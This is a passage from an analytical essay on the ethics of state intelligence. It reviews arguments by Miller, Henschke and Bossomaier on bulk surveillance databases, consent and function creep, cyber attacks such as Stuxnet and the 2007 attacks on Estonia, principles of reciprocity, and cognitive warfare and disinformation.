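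He concludes that the principle combines a rule of rationality, to take the means to one's ends, with a moral rule to do the least harm. The moral rule favours the metadata. Whose harm counts depends on the institution. Soldiers in a firefight need not spare enemy combatants, whereas police should try to protect suspects, bystanders and themselves. Intelligence officers working in their own country mainly have to limit harm to the target and to bystanders. The harm must also be proportionate. A police officer who can stop a fleeing pickpocket only by shooting him should not fire, even though a shot in the leg would do less harm than a fatal one.

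The camera example is simple because both methods are assumed to work equally well. In practice, as Miller concedes, some of what the officer wants may be found only in the suspect's conversations. The rule to do the least harm is then not enough, and the officer must also use proportionality to judge how much intrusion the extra information is worth. Collecting metadata is probably less intrusive than putting a camera in the home, but the Stanford phone study shows that it is not always the less intrusive choice.

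Discrimination, the rule against targeting the innocent, is less strict for intelligence officers than for soldiers. Soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians even for a good end, but an intelligence officer may sometimes deceive a terrorist's innocent relative to learn about the terrorist. Miller attributes the difference to the greater weight of the right to life. In *Truth-seeking and the principles of discrimination, necessity, proportionality and reciprocity*, Miller (2021) also loosens the principle of necessity. An agency may cultivate several informers where one would do, because several make the intelligence more reliable. An army could hardly justify shooting a large group of enemy soldiers because their deaths might prove useful.

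### From one suspect to a whole population

A bulk database makes all three principles harder to satisfy, because nearly everyone in it is innocent. Miller therefore considers single operations separately from the database as a whole. In an operation, officers have to ask whether they have a proper target, whether metadata would be enough, and whether the threat is grave enough to justify the intrusion. For the database, the question is whether the state should have it at all and, if so, for what general uses.

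Miller discusses necessity using a 2016 report on the British agencies' bulk powers by David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. These powers included intercepting communications, hacking into devices, and holding datasets such as passport and flight records. Anderson found that they played an important part in identifying and averting threats, and that alternatives, where they existed, were often "less effective, more dangerous, more resource-intensive, more intrusive or slower". Miller calls this a relatively weak notion of necessity, since an agency could call a database necessary just because the alternative takes more resources.

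The criticism applies to only part of Anderson's list. On Miller's analysis, an agency has good reason to reject a more dangerous or more intrusive alternative, because it does more harm. Miller also says that strict necessity has only a limited place in intelligence work. Anderson's finding is therefore compatible with much of what Miller says, but it settles less than the word "necessary" suggests, because justification still depends mostly on proportionality, which Anderson did not address.

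Miller and Bossomaier also argue that an agency that has to run many counter-terrorism operations in a short time may need a bulk database, even if no single operation does. Proportionality can likewise be judged by comparing all the successful operations with all the intrusions. For example, officers might search the records of a man they wrongly take for a terrorist's associate. The search might fail every test on its own and still form part of a long effort that exposed a network. The man could reply that the overall benefit does not justify what the agency did to him, and that reply has some force under a theory that treats privacy as his right.

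The total benefits and harms are also hard to compare. An agency can count the plots it stopped, but the harms include a weaker position for the individual against the state and a loss of public trust, which Miller describes as incremental and difficult to quantify. An assessment that includes only what officials can count will therefore tend to favour the database.

In his other 2021 essay, Miller looks for, but does not find, a limit that would hold even where a database is necessary, as the ban on killing civilians holds even where killing them would help to win a battle. He thinks that at some point collection gives the state so much power over its citizens that it compromises liberal democracy, but he cannot say where that point is. He also cannot say what grounds an agency needs before it intrudes on one person at home. Reasonable suspicion, the police standard, seems to him too demanding,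 because officers often need intelligence to discover whom to suspect.

Yet in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory*, Miller recommends extending the same standard, along with judicial warrants, to domestic metadata collection. Officials could not build a bulk database if they needed suspicion before collecting each person's records. If they need it only before looking at the records, the standard's effect depends largely on what counts as looking.

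### Data that only a machine reads

Defenders of bulk collection can argue that nobody really sees most of the people in the database, because software reads the records or analysts see them without names. Analysts look at an identified person only after the software has picked that person out, and by then, the argument goes, the software's finding provides reasonable suspicion. Miller repeats this argument in several works without quite accepting or rejecting it. He agrees that anonymity in the early stages reduces the intrusion, but he insists that the state intrudes on innocent people deliberately. Miller and Bossomaier call this an infringement of the principle of discrimination, even if a justified one.

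Their definition of privacy supports a stronger answer. It covers the possession of personal information as well as access to it, so people whose records are in a government database have lost some control over them even if no one looks. Defenders of machine reading need a different account, on which people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them. That account has some appeal, since storing data on a hard drive doesn't by itself tell anyone anything, but it doesn't address the worry about domination, because the state can still look whenever it likes.

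The claim about suspicion has a separate problem, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a database covers 50 million people, 500 of them terrorists, and the software flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and one in a thousand innocent people. It will flag 495 terrorists and about 50,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is about 1 per cent. That is a weak basis for suspicion, and officers would have to examine about 50,000 innocent people by name to find the 495 terrorists. Better software or a narrower search would improve the figures, but the agency would have to show that it had such software or had narrowed its search.

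### Whether citizens would agree

Miller and Bossomaier also argue that, in a liberal democracy, citizens must consent to a police or intelligence database even if it passes every other test. Citizens might accept a police database of fingerprints from everyone arrested on suspicion of a crime but reject a similar DNA database, although the two do about equally well on discrimination, necessity and proportionality. Consent may be given through elected representatives, or it may be hypothetical, based on what properly informed people would agree to. Innocent citizens might not object to a database that kept their records in anonymous form for a limited period if this was necessary to protect them from terrorists.

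Much depends on that last condition, and Anderson's finding does not strictly establish that it is met. Miller and Bossomaier also set a stricter standard for companies. They hold that people genuinely consent to Google's or Facebook's terms only if they can get a service of reasonable quality and price elsewhere without handing over their data. Citizens who object to the state's database have no comparable alternative.

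Some innocent people will refuse consent because they distrust the agencies. Miller and Bossomaier say that governments should respond by improving their agencies' performance and accountability rather than abandoning the databases. They add that the consent of the vast majority, together with the need for security, may override the privacy rights of a small minority who still refuse. This argument treats people with good reason for distrust, such as Martin Luther King Jr., in the same way as everyone else. Henschke, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*, recall that the FBI spied on King and sent him letters suggesting that he kill himself before his affairs became public.

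A majority also cannot give away the rights of people who refuse consent. If anything overrides those rights, it is the need for security. Consent is more useful as a check on the state, because it lets citizens reject a database that passes the other tests.

People can consent to a database only if they know what it is for. Function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for, undermines any consent they gave. Miller and Bossomaier cite the spread of metadata from a few counter-terrorism agencies to many parts of Western governments. In his chapter of the 2024 book, Henschke mentions an Australian measurement agency that wanted warrantless access to citizens' metadata to catch supermarkets selling underweight portions of meat. This resembles van den Hoven's idea of informational injustice, with the state moving data from one sphere into another.

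Miller and Bossomaier would require a separate justification whenever officials link databases that serve different purposes. This requirement would address the supermarket case, but it would do less to restrain an agency that moves data from one security purpose to another because, as Miller observes, the notion of national security is so open-ended that the agency can easily argue for the new use.

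### Foreigners

Foreigners have no vote on American surveillance law. The law behind PRISM is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Miller wrote in 2021 that the 2008 legislation allowed the NSA to monitor foreigners outside the United States without probable cause, but kept that protection for US citizens. It barred the agency from retaining data that proved irrelevant to its foreign intelligence purpose.

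Miller accepts that a government has special duties to its own citizens and may perhaps apply the three principles less strictly abroad. But he argues that if privacy is a human right, Germans have it as much as Americans do. He proposes that liberal democracies extend safeguards such as warrants to one another's citizens on a reciprocal basis. He thinks this would not work with authoritarian states, but that agencies should still distinguish those states' officials from their private citizens, whose rights their own governments already violate.

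### The framework left for another day

In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory*, Miller left a full ethical framework "for another day". In the 2024 book, Henschke and colleagues offer one based on the purposes of intelligence institutions. Henschke's chapter rewrites the conditions for beginning an operation. It replaces last resort with "logical resort", which makes Bellaby's ladder a rule by allowing an agency to do more as it becomes more aware of a threat.

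Miller replaces the requirement of a chance of success with a requirement that an operation or institution be fit for purpose, meaning that it reliably helps people make decisions about national security. His example of failure is "Curveball", the unreliable informant whose claims about mobile weapons plants influenced the American and British governments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Logical resort answers Miller's objection that intelligence comes first. Fitness for purpose is also a useful test for databases, and an agency would fail that test if it could not show which decisions its records had improved. The other changes suit databases less well because Henschke's version of just cause refers to a threat from a particular person, group or state, and logical resort depends on what the agency knows about the threat. A bulk database includes millions of people about whom the agency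 knows nothing to suggest a threat.

Miller's chapter in the same book largely repeats his 2021 treatment of bulk data, including his admission that it is difficult to know where proportionate use ends. He also still doubts that separate rules for starting and conducting intelligence work make sense, although the book's introduction says that all its authors support developing a just intelligence theory. The book gives officials usable questions about an operation against a known threat, but not the limit on bulk collection that Miller was looking for in 2021.

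## Miller and Henschke on cyber attacks and cognitive warfare, 2014 to 2025

In 2014 the Australian National University published *Mapping the Ethical Terrain*, a collection on cybersecurity in which Henschke proposed a procedure for deciding how to respond to a cyber attack. Anyone using such a procedure has to know what sort of act the attack was, because a state may respond differently to a crime, an act of war and an act of spying. Miller took up that question in "Cyber-attacks and 'Dirty Hands'" (2016), a chapter in a book that Henschke co-edited. He developed his answer in *Cyberconflict* (2024), written with Bossomaier.

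Miller argues that most cyber attacks by one state on another are a new form of covert political action, rather than acts of war or ordinary crimes. In covert political action, states fund coups, spread lies or sabotage an enemy's equipment, and deny having done so. In the late 1940s, for example, communist-controlled unions organised violent strikes in France and Italy with help from Moscow, and the CIA financed their opponents. Such operations let each side weaken the other without open war. Miller and Bossomaier call the digital version *covert political cyberaction*. The term covers attacks and some kinds of spying, but not defensive measures such as firewalls.

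### Three attacks and four kinds of harm

In 2007 attackers, presumably Russian, blocked the websites of Estonian banks, media and government departments by flooding them with traffic. Nobody died, and technicians restored the networks fairly quickly. Russia denied responsibility, and NATO, to which Estonia belongs, did not declare war. Later that year, in Operation Orchard, Israel broke into Syrian computer networks, disabled the air defences and bombed a nuclear facility. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The malware also spread to India and Indonesia, where it shut down computers that had nothing to do with Iran.

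The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber war, sets the threshold for war by injury, death and physical destruction. Miller and Bossomaier think two other kinds of harm might justify a war, or at least a damaging response short of war. *Cyberharm* is damage to software and data. *Institutional harm* undermines what an institution does, as when a security agency loses its secrets or a state loses control of its territory. Miller and Bossomaier do not sort their cases by these four kinds of harm, but a rough sorting would look like this.

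| Case | People | Physical objects | Software and data | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | No deaths | None | Services unavailable for a short time | Banks, media and government disrupted |
| Stuxnet | No known deaths | Centrifuges broken | Control systems corrupted, computers infected abroad | Nuclear programme disrupted |
| Operation Orchard | Danger to anyone at the site | Nuclear facility bombed | Air defence systems disabled | Syria lost control of its airspace |

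Miller and Bossomaier treat the first two as covert political action and Orchard as an act of war. Harm alone does not explain this division, and the governments' willingness to acknowledge the operations seems to matter about as much. Miller and Bossomaier describe Stuxnet as an attack on computer infrastructure, but it also made centrifuges spin until they broke. Orchard counts as war because of the bombing, which the cyber attack made possible. Yet Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, and no war followed.

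Miller and Bossomaier partly accept this. They allow that an attack can be both an act of war and covert political action if the attacker credibly denies it. They also say the threshold for war between nuclear powers should be very high, perhaps so high that no cyber attack could reach it in practice. This is sensible advice for a government deciding whether to fight, but it makes the label "short of war" a poor guide to how badly the victims were wronged.

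### Why the hands are dirty

In philosophy, an official has dirty hands after doing something wrong, and usually unlawful, for the sake of a greater good. For Miller and Bossomaier, the greater good is national security, and the wrong can take three forms. A state may deliberately and seriously harm innocent people, for example by answering a lethal cyber attack with one that opens the floodgates of the attacker's dam and drowns villagers. It may harm guilty people far more than they deserve. Or it may break a morally justified law, as in their example of Stuxnet. Any of these acts might be right on balance, but the people it seriously harms still have a complaint.

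To illustrate excessive harm to the guilty, Miller and Bossomaier imagine a state that cuts off an enemy's electricity in midwinter to stop the enemy's agencies from stealing secrets, a theft that most of the enemy's citizens support. The example seems misclassified, because the cold would also harm innocent people, such as children and the adults who opposed the theft.

Miller and Bossomaier think covert action is unlike both fighting a just war by the rules and making a lawful arrest, neither of which gives soldiers or police dirty hands. It fits just war theory badly because its purpose is to harm an enemy without starting a war, the laws of war require soldiers to fight openly, and national security covers more than the defence of territory. It fits law enforcement no better, since the agents usually break the law of the country they act against, and no international police force or court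 can reliably deal with the attacks they are answering. Miller and Bossomaier conclude that states are in a "cyberstate of nature", but think morality still applies there. For example, Russia's political interest in attacking Estonia did not justify the attack.

### Two principles of reciprocity

Self-defence, necessity, proportionality and discrimination all apply in this state of nature, in modified forms. Miller adds reciprocity, which comes in two versions.

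Under the *retrospective* principle, a state may respond in kind to another state's unjustified attack, whether or not it needs to do so to defend itself. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory*, Miller sets two limits on this. The state's responses, taken together, may not do more harm than the original wrong. They must also serve a morally justifiable political purpose, namely national security, and not just whatever is in the state's interest.

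The *prospective* principle permits a response in kind to bring about a stable and morally justifiable agreement, under international law, in which states stop attacking one another or attack only rarely. A past or present attack must trigger the response, which must be likely both to deter further attacks and to help bring about the agreement.

Miller and Bossomaier concede that such an agreement is unlikely soon, though one covering attacks on critical infrastructure might be possible. If agreement is unlikely, a state can seldom show that its attack is likely to lead to one, so the prospective principle permits very few attacks. Nearly all attacks must then be justified by the retrospective principle, which they do not expect to reduce the number of attacks by much. They also grant that a rule of revenge may be acceptable when one party follows it and disastrous when everyone does. This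 is a danger between states that each believe the other struck first.

A government that wanted to hit back harder could also avoid the limit on harm simply by calling its retaliation self-defence. The limit applies only to reciprocity, and Miller and Bossomaier say that a necessary act of self-defence may do more harm than the attack it responds to.

### Spying on allies and on rivals

The two principles also underlie Miller's proposal that democracies extend safeguards such as warrants to one another's citizens. He treats the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as one cluster of states and the liberal democracies of the European Union as another. The prospective principle applies within and between the clusters, where the risk of being spied on in return would discourage governments from breaking such an agreement.

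American spying on Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, shows what this would involve. Under the prospective principle, Germany could spy on American officials in reply only to reach an agreement, and would have to stop once the Americans complied. Under the retrospective principle, it could spy for its own security without offering to stop. Miller wants democracies to move from the retrospective principle to the prospective one, but he does not say how a government could tell that an ally had stopped spying, given that good espionage is hard to detect.

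Miller thinks the retrospective principle governs spying on authoritarian states such as China and North Korea, and that there are few constraints on doing so for national security. He makes an exception for private citizens, who should have good reason to believe that foreign democracies routinely spy on their rulers but rarely on them. It is difficult to see how an agency that collects foreign communications in bulk could give them that assurance.

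### A power grid for a power grid

Miller and Bossomaier themselves raise the hardest case for the theory, in which State B disables State A's electricity grid with a cyber attack and State A considers doing the same to B.

A has a reason to act in self-defence, since a state may defend its infrastructure even if nobody threatens its territory. Necessity rules out the counter-attack if better firewalls would protect A's grid. Proportionality requires A to compare the harm to B's people with the good of preventing further attacks. The plan fails the test of discrimination on any ordinary reading. Miller and Bossomaier say that A can scarcely attack B's grid without intending to harm innocent citizens, and that those who suffer most, or die, will probably be the sick, the poor, the very old and the very young. They compare such an attack to a biological one.

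They respond by relaxing the principle. They think a state that kept to the strict version would have to either put up with unacceptable attacks or go to war, and war would be worse for the innocent. Soft cyberweapons (malware and the like) also do not kill directly, and an innocent person's claim not to lose an internet connection is weaker than the claim not to be shot.

This is a good argument for attacking something other than the grid. Later in the chapter, Miller and Bossomaier say that a state might be justified in deliberately disabling innocent people's electronic communications if this did not indirectly cause death or serious injury. A three-hour power cut on a mild afternoon might meet that condition, but a week-long cut in January would endanger people who depend on electric heating or on medical equipment at home. The relaxed principle therefore does not cover the most harmful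 attacks on the grid, even though the grid case led them to relax it.

The choice between endurance, war and an attack on civilians also leaves out some options. State A could attack the computers of the unit that attacked it, or impose economic sanctions, which Miller and Bossomaier list among possible responses. The theory also treats B's citizens oddly. If B is authoritarian, Miller's essay on espionage gives their private messages stringent protection, while the later chapter might let A cut off their electricity. He could reply that agencies choose to spy every day, whereas A is answering a serious attack. But the citizens did not launch that attack, and under an authoritarian government they had little chance of preventing it.

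### Knowing whom to answer, and letting them know

Retaliation is justified only against the state that attacked, but covert attackers try to hide their identity. The American security firm Mandiant traced thefts of data to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Miller and Bossomaier point out that the United States cannot send investigators there to question staff and remove the computers. Some Russian ransomware gangs also appear to work for the state in some operations and for themselves in others, so proving that a gang carried out an attack does not prove that the Russian state was responsible.

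Miller and Bossomaier reply that attribution is more than a technical problem. Like detectives, investigators can weigh motive, ability and opportunity alongside computer evidence and testimony, and the forensic methods are improving. A denial may also be credible enough to let both governments avoid a war without deceiving the victim's intelligence service. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can ever know who was responsible. But the accused can challenge a detective's conclusion in court, whereas a government that retaliates in secret acts on evidence that only its own officials have examined. If they are wrong, it has attacked the grid of a country that did nothing.

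Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. If State B cannot tell that its blackout was a reply, or which of its own operations provoked it, it does not know what to stop doing. One could respond by drawing on Miller and Bossomaier's discussion of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who spied for Britain and was poisoned in England in 2018. Russia denied involvement, but arguably wanted its citizens to understand the message. A deniable act can therefore carry a threat, but it is much less suited to building an agreement under international law, because other states have to see that the reply followed a rule and ended when the provocation did. Voters in a democracy also cannot judge a reply they never hear about. Miller and Bossomaier call the accountability of those who carry out covert action an important question.

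### Whether the new category is needed

Sleat (2017), in *Just cyber war?*, argues that cyber war does not require reinventing just war theory. He asks when a cyber attack gives a state just cause for war, and he takes what he calls the human perspective, in contrast to theories built on the ethics of information.

He and Miller may not disagree much about the gravest cases, since Miller also thinks that just war theory applies when cyber attacks are part of a conventional war. They differ more over harm to data and institutions. From a human perspective, the collapse of a welfare system matters because people go hungry, and that seems a better explanation than one that treats harm to the system's data as important in itself. Miller's case for a separate theory is stronger for smaller attacks. Under just war theory, Estonia may have no cause for war, but Estonia also wants to know whether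 it may shut down a Russian server. A defender of just war theory could extend necessity and proportionality to that question, which is largely what Miller does. His main addition is reciprocity, which is also the part of his theory that most needs defending.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations, supports Miller's classification on different grounds. His book *Age of Deception* (2025) treats cyber conflict as "secret statecraft", the use of organised deception for strategic advantage, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. His cases range from the Enigma codes to Stuxnet and Israel's 2024 attack on Hezbollah through its pagers. He thinks the success of such operations depends less on technical superiority than on the political and institutional setting, because the deceiver exploits trust.

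Lindsay also doubts that cyber attacks alone can cripple a country's critical infrastructure. If he is right, states will rarely face the choice that leads Miller to relax the protection of innocent people. The reviewer, a US Air Force officer, objects that Lindsay relies on open sources and so may miss what governments keep classified. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how common or damaging state attacks are. It also applies to Miller's examples, which are operations that became public.

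### Cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare targets what people believe and how they think, whereas the cyber attacks on Estonia targeted computers. Miller and Bossomaier say that it differs from older propaganda because it addresses entire populations and tries to change their ways of thinking, while a wartime lie might only hide the number of casualties. It often promotes no doctrine. For example, Russian officials have spread both anti-vaccine conspiracy theories and American nationalism in the United States to set Americans against one another.

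Henschke's book *Cognitive Warfare* (2025) asks whether liberal democracies may also use information to influence foreign populations. In his chapter *Foundational Moral and Political Values*, he argues that human dignity and political autonomy should guide and constrain these democracies.

*Grey Matters in Technologies*, an earlier chapter by Henschke (2025), describes a case to which the values can be applied. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, grew out of a British firm that had run influence operations for militaries. The consultancy used apps that collected data from both their users and their users' Facebook friends. In Australia, 53 people used one such app, which reportedly yielded data on about 310,000 people. The consultancy built psychological profiles, which Henschke treats as virtual identities, and wrote messages to exploit the biases it found, including latent racial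 bias. He objects that people had not given informed consent, that the purpose was political, and that the consultancy came to work with Russian interests.

Henschke also describes a milder predecessor, in which Barack Obama's 2012 campaign asked supporters to click a button that urged selected Facebook friends to register or vote. About one in five of those friends did so. Consent does not cleanly distinguish the two cases, since the friends had not asked the campaign to select them. Autonomy distinguishes them better, because someone who gets a message from a friend about registering to vote knows what the friend wants and can ignore it, whereas a message designed to work on a prejudice is meant to get around the reader's judgement. Exploiting a person's prejudice is also an affront to their dignity.

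Miller and Bossomaier's rules are more specific. In peacetime, a democracy under this kind of attack may block the hostile state's propaganda and send that state's population counter-narratives that are neither false nor manipulative. It may aim disinformation only at culpable people, such as members of the security agencies. In a just war, they would also let a state lie to innocent enemy civilians, for example to destroy their well-founded confidence in their army, if the lie is effective, no less harmful means would work as well, and the harm is proportionate. Political autonomy counts against such a lie even in wartime, because the lie deprives civilians of knowledge they need to judge their government's war. Henschke's values might still permit it as the lesser evil, but they make the civilians' loss clearer.

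Miller and Bossomaier defend blocking foreign propaganda by arguing that citizens have a right to address their own political community through the mass media and that foreign officials do not. Citizens jointly have a right to listen to those officials or to refuse, and their elected government may refuse for them by banning a channel such as Russia's RT. Miller and Bossomaier would still protect private conversations with Russians. The step from a joint right to a ban is weak because it allows a majority that does not want to watch RT to stop a minority that does, including students of Russian politics who may have good reasons to watch it. If political autonomy includes deciding for oneself which sources to consult, it counts against the ban as well as the propaganda.

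In *Cognitive Warfare*, a review of Henschke's book, Sharma (2026) complains that Henschke's two values give too little guidance on how to tell a counter-narrative from manipulation. Suppose a democracy at peace wants people in an authoritarian state to see accurate figures about a rigged election, and posts them through accounts that pretend to belong to local residents. Respect for political autonomy is a reason to give people the figures, but also a reason not to deceive them about who is posting them. A handout for Miller's lecture *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility* contains a more definite rule, that nobody has a moral right to amplify a message through fake accounts. By that rule, the democracy should post the figures under its own name, although censors could then block them much more easily.
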